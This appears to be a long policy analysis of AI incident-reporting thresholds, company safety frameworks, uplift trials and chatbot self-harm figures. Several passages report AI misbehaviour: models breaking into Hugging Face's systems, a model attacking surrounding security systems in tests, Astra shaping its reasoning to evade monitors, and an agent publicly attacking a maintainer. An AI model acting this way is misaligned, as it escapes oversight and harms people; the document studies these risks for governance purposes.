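Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how criteria of this kind perform on real cases. They built their own framework from AI laws and from reporting rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. It has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. **Causation:** was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
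2. **Scope:** does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough, even if nobody is hurt.
4. **Pattern:** does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
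5. **Harm:** does the harm fit a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread:** does containing it require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility:** does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrowly averted incident expose a weakness in other systems or countries?

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents and varied the facts to see when the result would change. A result of "escalate" means an incident needs international coordination, "alert" means governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

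| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used the coding tool Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Researchers entered an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Little harm, but a serious near miss |
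| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
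| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent chats by a future school shooter | Discard | AI not in the causal chain |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and irreversibility |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and irreversibility |

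Five incidents therefore led to escalation and two to alerts, and the assessors discarded three. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. It struggled with harms that build up over many small interactions, because nobody can tell, for any one conversation, whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

The exercise shows where such criteria fail, but it does not give an error rate for any law, because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. They base their criticisms of the European and California laws on reading the texts, as they stood in April 2026, alongside the cases.

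### One image or the whole series

At the peak of the incident involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, users generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, some of them of minors. Gomez and colleagues, who take the figure from the research group AI Forensics, suggest that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on the five-level severity scale. A full day at the peak rate would produce about 160,000 images, and an assessor who judged them one at a time would escalate none. Gomez and colleagues rate the images as a group at level 4 or 5.

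The higher rating is less secure than it sounds because it seems to have depended on the assessors' judgment that the harm was severe, which is how regulators had treated it. Elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues report that the series reached only level 3 in each category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Those descriptions have no good place for distress or loss of dignity, and the framework can't combine a 3 in one category with a 3 in another. The hourly figure also doesn't show the number of victims, since the 160,000 images could depict 160,000 people once each or 1,000 people 160 times each.

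Adding the images together would not make them reportable in California. Users making sexual images is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the state's definition of catastrophic risk, and it is doubtful whether humiliation counts as "serious injury". In the EU, a breach of fundamental-rights law has no minimum number of victims, but an image generator is not usually a high-risk system. EU legislators instead chose a ban that does not depend on the number of images. From 2 December 2026, the EU prohibits AI systems that are intended to produce such images or that foreseeably and repeatably produce them without adequate safeguards.

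The EU already adds incidents together in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms. As Gomez and colleagues describe the detailed rules, firms must combine related incidents that share a root cause. The rules also set several moderate thresholds:

- more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected
- disruption lasting more than 24 hours
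- two or more EU member states affected
- a financial impact above €100,000

Suppose a faulty update locks 30,000 different customers out of a bank on each of four days. Each day's total is below the client threshold, but the combined total of 120,000 is above it. The same rule would count the Grok images as one incident, because one feature with weak safeguards produced them all.

Assessors still have to decide how broadly to define the cause. If they define it as Grok's image feature, one company holds all the records. If they define it as image generators in general, the records are spread across competitors that can't see one another's data. A definition as narrow as one particular prompt would break the series up again. Gomez and colleagues propose separate time windows for technical, capability and contextual causes, and say that detecting patterns across developers would require companies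 to share data.

### Waiting for someone to be hurt

If a spy copies a frontier model's weights, the spy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But under California's SB 53, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until it leads to death or bodily injury. (Gomez and colleagues also mention property damage, but that wording comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers.) The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. Of California's four reporting triggers, only the one for deceptive models applies before any harm has occurred. The EU also requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights.

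The World Health Organization's rules, by contrast, require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting injuries. For example, a developer may know that its model helped someone with a weapon but never learn what the person did next, while the police may find the weapon without knowing about the model.

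California does get some earlier warning by other means. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But those summaries cover what a company thinks could go wrong, and a theft might not appear in one for months.

### Harm without an event

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for a harm that continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end and no single event to report. Their main example is psychological harm among chatbot users, which may affect hundreds of thousands of people a week. A standing condition differs from an OECD hazard because it is already hurting people.

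A reporting rule based on events works badly here. It would be triggered constantly if any cross-border harm counted, and never if it required a distinct incident. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from banking, where firms track fraud losses and act when they exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and then set the levels or increases that require a report.

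This uses the recent past as the baseline instead of a world without AI, and a serious drawback is that steady harm can go unreported. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 users ill every week, and the company must report a rise of 20 per cent. It would have to report an increase to 1,200 illnesses a week but could leave a steady 1,000 unreported for years. The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to the count or the rate. If the number of users grows by half and the danger to each stays the same, weekly illnesses rise to 1,500, which would trigger a threshold based on the count but not one based on the rate. Gomez and colleagues also allow for fixed thresholds in particular categories of harm, which would be necessary to detect a level that was too high from the start.

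They also want severity ratings to account for who is affected. A chatbot that reinforces delusions is more dangerous to a user with psychosis than to most people, but existing scales treat the two alike. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they don't use the results to grade incidents.

### The case for high thresholds

A high, countable threshold makes it clear what a company must do. A court can check whether there were more than 50 casualties, which matters when California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The EU's wording is much harder to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that before a provider can report a breach of fundamental-rights law, it has to identify all the relevant obligations, decide what would breach each one and work out how a breach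 would appear in its data. High thresholds also keep the number of reports manageable. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could produce more complaints of harm than a small state office could investigate, and the few reports about disasters might be overlooked.

A developer may be unable to tell whether even a precise threshold has been met, because deaths and injuries happen in homes and hospitals, outside its systems. California's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't look for casualties may never have to report any. A government is also likely to hear about a disaster with 51 victims without the developer's help, although it may not hear about the model's part in it. DORA's financial threshold is roughly one ten-thousandth of California's and just as easy to count, which suggests that a threshold can be precise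 without being enormous.

A better reason to keep some thresholds high is that fines discourage people from volunteering information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that safety-critical industries rarely use one system both to learn from accidents and to hold companies responsible. The EU's draft guidance nevertheless has both aims, with early warning and accountability among its purposes, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). US aviation largely separates them, with at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. A state could do the same for AI by keeping fines for failures to report the gravest harms and opening a confidential channel for everything else. The public can already use California's reporting channel, but only for critical safety incidents, so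 harm to one person from a chatbot's advice usually doesn't qualify.

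## How AI companies set thresholds for severe harm

The reporting laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, but the companies that build the largest models also set their own thresholds, which apply earlier. Each company describes a harm it wants to prevent, works out which capabilities could lead to it, and tests new models for those capabilities. If a model reaches a threshold, the company needs to add stronger safeguards before releasing it or, at the highest level, before continuing development.

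A company may need a baseline twice, first to decide which capabilities are dangerous and then to decide how strong the safeguards must be. For the first decision, OpenAI uses a hypothetical world without modern AI as its baseline. For the second, it also considers what its competitors have released.

### How much harm, and how fast

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* use similar criteria but very different amounts of harm.

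| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | "Large scale, devastating" effects; for cyberattacks, large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Areas covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control |
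| Baseline for choosing areas | Existing tools without frontier AI, such as those of 2021 | Existing tools without general-purpose AI; no year given |
| Actors | Novices, experts and the model itself | People with low, moderate or high skill, including those working for states, and the model itself |
| Time horizon | None in years; harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy | As for OpenAI |

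OpenAI's minimums are far above the legal thresholds in California and New York. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's minimums are about 40 times the states' limit for casualties and 200 times their limit for money. A cyberattack that killed 500 people and destroyed $20 billion of property would exceed both state limits but neither of OpenAI's. OpenAI set its minimums high so that the gravest risks would get enough attention, and it handles smaller harms by other means. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU AI Act, acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

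Severity alone does not earn a capability a threshold. OpenAI applies five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the minimum in the table.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at the same scale or cost, or with the same skills, using existing tools but no frontier AI.
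- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI has not set a threshold for nuclear weapons, despite the grave danger they pose. Its Preparedness Framework lists them for further research, partly because researchers cannot fully study their development outside classified settings. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it judged that the risks did not meet its criteria.

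The last criterion serves as a time horizon. Suppose an AI system causes 500 deaths a year for 20 years. The total of 10,000 is well above OpenAI's minimum, but the capability behind them would probably not meet the criterion, because the deaths would occur slowly and someone could repair the system at any point. A capability that could kill 2,000 people in a week would meet it. This distinction has a sensible basis, since a company can respond to slow harm after it appears but needs safeguards against a pandemic in place beforehand. That justifies acting early on sudden harms, but it doesn't justify rating slow harms as less severe.

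Meta, whose earlier framework OpenAI credits as an influence, uses almost the same criterion and leaves gradual harms to its other safety work. Its minimum is less clear. One of its cyber scenarios includes an attack that holds a single company to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets. A loss of $100 million could well be "significant" to that company, though it is one two-thousandth of $200 billion. Another scenario is mass fraud, in which the harm is the sum of many victims' losses. California's law might count those losses separately because of its "single incident" rule.

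Meta's thresholds for loss of control depend on whether people could still evaluate a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards, not on the number of victims. Meta assumes that without that ability a catastrophe would eventually follow, but doesn't try to predict when or how. This avoids guessing at a death toll for an event with no precedent, but leaves no way to compare the severity of a loss of control with that of a chemical attack.

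### OpenAI's fixed years

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and the lower one, High, includes an explicit baseline. A model reaches High if it gives a novice with a basic technical background in the subject "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known weapon, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It reaches the upper level, Critical, if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process itself. Switching from novices to experts makes sense, because an expert may already know how to make a known weapon and would gain little from help that greatly improves a novice's chances.

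OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline for judging a model's effect on AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024.

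OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are absolute tests of what a model can do, without reference to a baseline year. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. However, OpenAI used the "net new" criterion when it chose to track cybersecurity.

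OpenAI first applied the Critical level to its Astra model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported early evidence that Astra might qualify, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this two weeks later. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws. In expert-led assessments, it had also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The classification didn't require an estimate of what attackers could have done without Astra. It would have been the same if a competitor had an equally capable model, which makes the threshold stable, but it doesn't show how much danger Astra added.

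Under the 2025 text, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued. OpenAI declared Astra Critical in the same post in which it declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the launch two days later.

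#### The promised rewrite

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the August announcement as a rewrite, but OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and announced no new minimum for deaths or dollars. It still relied on the existing thresholds when it released Astra in September, so the comparison with 2021 remained part of its rules then. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was working on a further framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risks of a training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how it isolates, monitors and tests models from training to release.

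The changes came partly in response to a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in fell far short of the framework's standard of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, yet it led OpenAI to stop some of its research and tighten the rest. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do, and a threshold based on capability gives no protection when the company misjudges that capability.

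### Meta's looser causal test

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a defined path to a catastrophe. As Williams and colleagues describe it, a model counted as critical only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". That is a but-for test applied to a single product, so if Meta and a competitor both had models that could supply the missing help, neither would be critical. (Insurers meet the same problem when two causes overlap.)

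The second version relies mainly on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta now has three levels:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios.
- **High:** deploying the model could substantially contribute to at least one.
- **Critical:** continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute, or deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the deployment it plans.

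If Meta's model and another on the market were equally dangerous, Meta's would now be rated at least High. The second half of the Critical definition still uses the but-for test, but the test matters less than before because Meta will release a High model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. A Critical rating mainly adds restrictions on development and on who inside the company can handle the model.

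"Substantially" is a matter of judgement, and two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the level. A model that explained one difficult step out of 20 might count as a substantial contributor if novices usually fail at that step, but a minor one if they usually fail at a different step.

Meta still uses a pre-AI baseline to choose its scenarios. An outcome must be "net new", and several of the cyber scenarios require the attack to take significantly less time or money than it would without frontier AI. One of them also includes a comparison with humans, because it concerns flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find. Suppose such a team would need six weeks and $200,000 to find a flaw, and Meta's model needs two days and $5,000. The saving counts even if a competitor's model can do the same for $6,000, because the baseline excludes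 all frontier AI.

Elsewhere in its process, Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies', to anticipate risks and choose tests. It also considers evaluations of other models, and incidents involving them, when it assesses the risk that remains after mitigation. This information would serve as a post-AI baseline only if Meta subtracted the other models' risk from that of its own model.

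### How a control group sets the baseline

Companies can estimate uplift by running a randomised uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with or without a model, then compare how many in each group succeed. The people without the model are the control group, and whatever the researchers allow them to use is the baseline.

In a hypothetical trial, 400 novices are split into four groups of 100. They all have internet access and do a harmless exercise that requires similar skills to the dangerous task.

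| What the group can use | Successes out of 100 | Uplift from the new model, measured against this group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10 | 20 percentage points (3 times as many successes) |
| Internet and an older model | 25 | 5 points (1.2 times) |
| Internet and an expert's help | 40 | −10 points (0.75 times) |
| Internet and the new model | 30 | – |

From the same 30 successes, a company could report that its model triples a novice's chances, that it barely improves on the previous model, or that it is worse than asking an expert. The comparison with an expert is the least reassuring, even though it gives a negative number, because very few people planning an attack have an expert willing to help them. A control group is a good counterfactual only if its members have the same resources that the people of concern would have without the model.

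The "internet only" group is also hard to set up, because search engines now display AI-written answers and many web pages contain AI-written text. If 18 people in that group succeeded because of this help, the uplift would fall from 20 points to 12, even though the new model had not changed. To reproduce OpenAI's 2021 baseline, researchers would have to switch off AI answers in search, exclude web pages published after 2021, and ideally replace any other software that has improved since then.

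The choice of participants can matter just as much. If 70 of 100 experts succeeded with the internet and 75 with the new model, the uplift for experts would be 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for novices. The length of the trial can also affect the result. An afternoon trial may show more uplift than a two-month trial, because people given two months could find the same information without the model. It may also show less, because people may need two months to put the model's advice to use.

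Stricter baselines also require larger trials. With 100 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 9 to 31 points, so the model almost certainly helped. For the 5-point difference it runs from about −7 to 17, which is compatible with no effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, researchers would need about 60 people per group for the 20-point difference and 1,250 for the 5-point difference. A company that compares its model with an older one in a small trial will therefore often find "no significant uplift", even if the new model is somewhat more dangerous.

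Safeguards affect the new model's side of the comparison. If the public version refused most of the relevant questions, perhaps only 12 novices would succeed with it, and the uplift over the internet would be 2 points. OpenAI instead tests a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals, and Meta typically tests before it applies its safety measures. Meta aims for an upper bound on the risk, whereas OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of it.

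### How small increases add up

In the trial, the group using an older model is a post-AI baseline, and the group working without AI is a pre-AI baseline. Alaga and Chen's distinction between the two matters most when companies release models one after another.

Suppose a company, or a whole industry, releases a model only if it adds no more than 5 per cent to the risk posed by the best model already available. If each release adds 4 per cent and becomes the baseline for the next, the risk after n releases is 1.04ⁿ times its starting level.

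| Release | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4% | 4% |
| 2nd | 4% | 8% |
| 5th | 4% | 22% |
| 10th | 4% | 48% |
| 18th | 4% | 103% |

If a company allows each release to raise risk by up to 5 per cent over the previous one, and each release raises it by 4 per cent, every release passes. By the tenth release, though, the risk is 48 per cent above its starting level, and by the eighteenth it has more than doubled. If the limit were measured from the starting level instead, the second release would fail.

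This could happen without anyone cheating, and uplift trials would be unlikely to reveal it. If 50 per cent of the control group succeeded with the previous model and 52 per cent of the other group succeeded with the new one, a relative increase of 4 per cent, researchers would need roughly 9,800 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has called the problem "risk creep", as Williams and colleagues report, and has suggested that companies harmonise how they measure marginal risk.

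The calculation assumes that defences do not improve. If hospitals, software companies and the police became 4 per cent better at preventing harm with each release, the total would hardly change. This is a reason to measure the defences, because a company that compares its model only with the previous one doesn't find out whether defences have kept pace.

A fixed baseline also has problems. Once every leading model is far more helpful than the tools of 2021, all of them exceed the threshold and the comparison no longer separates them. It also gives a poor estimate of what withholding one of them would achieve. If nine equally capable models are already available, releasing a tenth may change little, even if it is very dangerous compared with 2021. A company deciding what safeguards a model needs could use the fixed comparison to establish how dangerous the model is, and a comparison with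 currently available tools to estimate what the safeguards would prevent. If the company published both, outsiders could see when the danger had grown relative to 2021 even though the current comparison showed little change.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

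| Company and date | What the framework provides |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower its safeguards if another developer has passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards; would then press for US regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust its security level if its model is not "meaningfully different" from public models with weaker security |
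| Meta, February 2025 | Counted a model as critical only if the threat scenario would not occur without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers the uplift over other available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Considers the uplift over public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

These clauses were fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic adopted the broader wording in October 2024. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. Under its February 2025 framework, whether it adopted its protocols depended on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but the company deleted that line in September.

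OpenAI attaches the most detailed conditions to its clause on weakening safeguards in response to a competitor. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. Even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause, the internal group that reviews its safeguards considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". A model can therefore be rated High against a 2021 baseline while its safeguards are judged partly against the models of 2026.

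#### The companies' reasoning

The companies argue that safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model has none, because anyone the safeguards block can switch to the other model. The safeguards still cost money and inconvenience legitimate users, and the company that adds them may lose business. Williams and colleagues accept that this argument is intuitively reasonable, but note that none of the frameworks mentions competitive pressure.

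The argument is most convincing for theft. If anyone can download a model, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing an equally capable one, and expensive security for that model protects little except the company's investment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies consider which models are already downloadable when they decide how much security a model needs. It is less clear whether companies may use the same comparison to relax the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

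For misuse, the companies' argument depends on whether people who are refused help by one model switch to another. Suppose 1,000 people a year seek help with a crime. A competitor's unprotected model helps 600 of them, and the other 400 use only the careful company's model, which refuses 90 per cent of them, so 640 people get help in total. If the careful company dropped its safeguards, the number would rise to 1,000, an increase of 56 per cent. But if everyone it refused switched to the competitor, 1,000 people would get help either way, and the companies' argument would be right.

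#### What a company would have to verify

Williams and colleagues divide the claim that weaker safeguards would do no harm into three steps:

1. **The other model has crossed the threshold.** Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Public claims about a competitor's model may be incomplete or exaggerated.
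2. **Its safeguards really are weaker.** Developers keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always infer them from a model's behaviour. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different methods.
3. **Lowering one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.** The company has to decide what "meaningful" is, and which safeguards it could weaken and by how much.

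The first two errors, overestimating a competitor's model and underestimating that model's safeguards, would each lead a company to think it has permission to relax. If a company had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right at each of the three steps, it would get all three right only 73 per cent of the time. The frameworks don't explain how companies would carry out the steps.

The third step is likely to fail for accidents, even with perfect information. If a safeguard prevents one serious accident a year per million users, a company with 50 million users that removes it will cause 50 more accidents a year, whatever its competitors do. Bad medical advice is an example, since the people harmed did not seek out a model that would harm them. Williams and colleagues add that risks can compound, because two models with slightly different strengths may be more dangerous together than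 either is alone.

This also helps settle part of the dispute over the LessWrong post that rejected marginal risk as an excuse. If its two careless laboratories each have an independent 1 per cent monthly chance of starting a pandemic, the combined risk is 1.99 per cent and each laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points, so marginal risk, correctly calculated, excuses neither. The excuse is much stronger in the commenter's example of a race between three developers, because only the first to succeed matters. Competitor clauses are defensible only to the extent that the harm resembles such a race, and even then a small marginal risk does not justify racing.

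#### A floor that can move

Williams and colleagues worry that one careless developer could give several others a reason to relax their safeguards at once, or that standards across the industry could slip a little with every release. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor only slightly limits how far it could weaken its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor's blocked 60 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 61 per cent and still keep this promise. The share of dangerous requests that got through would rise from 5 per cent to 39 per cent. Only the separate condition about overall risk would prevent this, and a company would find that condition the hardest to check. An outside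 body could usefully verify the three steps before any change took effect, since the company asking for the exception also benefits from it.

### Safer than the last model

On paper, the final decision to release a model depends on its absolute risk. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so a model could be safer than its predecessor and still fail because too much risk remains. But OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what probability of harm is low enough, and much of the evidence the company published for Astra compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

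OpenAI reports that, in tests with prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards, Sol refused 59 per cent of requests for prohibited cyber assistance and Astra refused 91.5 per cent. The share that succeeded fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, almost a fivefold drop. But if Astra's help made each successful attacker five times as dangerous, the improvement would roughly cancel out. And if people made 10,000 such attempts a year with Astra at the same success rate, 850 would still succeed. Estimating absolute risk would require the real number of attempts, the proportion that lead to attacks and the damage those attacks do.

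OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of completing a difficult task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the simulated tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it does not rule out rare failures. If there had been 100 tests, seeing no attempts would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, a million comparable tasks would produce about 30,000 attempts.

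Comparing a model with its predecessor can also show that it got worse in some respects. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. No single number combines these findings with the higher refusal rate, so someone has to judge whether the total risk went up or down.

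Estimates of absolute risk are much less certain than comparisons with competitors, but they don't shrink when a competitor is careless. A company that estimated a 0.2 per cent annual chance of severe harm from its own models would have to defend that figure whatever the rest of the industry did. Even a strict limit for each company, however, would not cap the total risk to the public. If ten companies each accepted a 0.2 per cent chance and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one case of severe harm would be about 2 per cent a year. Capping that total would require a limit on the combined risk, which no company can enforce on its competitors.

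## Chatbot conversations about self-harm

A chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal user falls outside both California's reporting threshold and OpenAI's thresholds for severe harm. But this is one of the few AI harms for which a company has published figures on how often the danger arises. Analysts could use the same figures to conclude either that the harm rose by two thirds between 2024 and 2025 or that it fell by more than two fifths.

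### OpenAI's figures

The main source is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the percentage of users who show three kinds of distress. The last column multiplies those percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users that month, a figure from ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Weekly users |
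|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would overcount them. Later authors have also mixed up the rows. Gomez and colleagues give 0.07 per cent, or about 500,000 people, as the share with risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation", but OpenAI's suicide figure alone implies more than twice that number.

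OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers substantially because the conversations are rare. If its detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, those errors would account for two thirds of the 0.15 per cent.

Most of the more recent figures are user counts. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and more than 1 billion by September. If the share with signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, it would have amounted to 1.5 million people a week by September. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports safer responses in difficult tests but doesn't update that share. Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

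### More harm or less

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to test their method for monitoring AI incidents. They filled in their four-part template as follows:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and conversational AI systems
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the system encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them
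- **Timeframe:** one calendar year, first 2024 and then 2025

They sort the evidence for an answer into four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a crash register. In tier 2 the analyst combines partial sources, and in tier 3 experts estimate a range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst is in tier 4 and gives no estimate. Mengesha and colleagues found no public count of the conversations they were interested in, so they made tier 2 estimates, in which they have medium confidence:

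1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers scaled these numbers up to cover all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and assumed that 18 per cent of users were American. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. **Relevant conversations.** They applied OpenAI's 0.15 per cent to both years and all chatbots, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
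3. **Bad responses.** From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that ChatGPT responded badly in 60 per cent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. They assumed that other chatbots did the same.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
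| Share of relevant conversations that went wrong | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

Absolute harm rose because the number of users grew faster than the chatbots improved. A health service planning for people in crisis would use the total of 4 million, while an engineer checking whether new safeguards work would look at the fall to 33 per cent. There is also a case for comparing 2025 with what the older models would have done. At 2024's failure rate, 7.2 million conversations would have gone wrong in 2025, so the improvement prevented about 3.2 million failures.

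News reports would have been a poor substitute for these estimates. Mengesha and colleagues counted one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025 after removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD monitor's entries. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of volunteer-submitted reports, the count rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries about general patterns, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users.

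#### How firm the verdict is

Mengesha and colleagues label a harm "Mitigating" when exposure rises and harm per exposure falls, and "Escalating" when both rise. To allow for error, they assumed their harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many possible values within roughly those ranges. The simulations gave a weight of 58.6 per cent to Mitigating, 9.8 per cent to Escalating and 31.6 per cent to "Unclassifiable", which includes cases where either trend is too small to call. On these assumptions, Mitigating is about six times as likely as Escalating. But the error ranges are rough judgements, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

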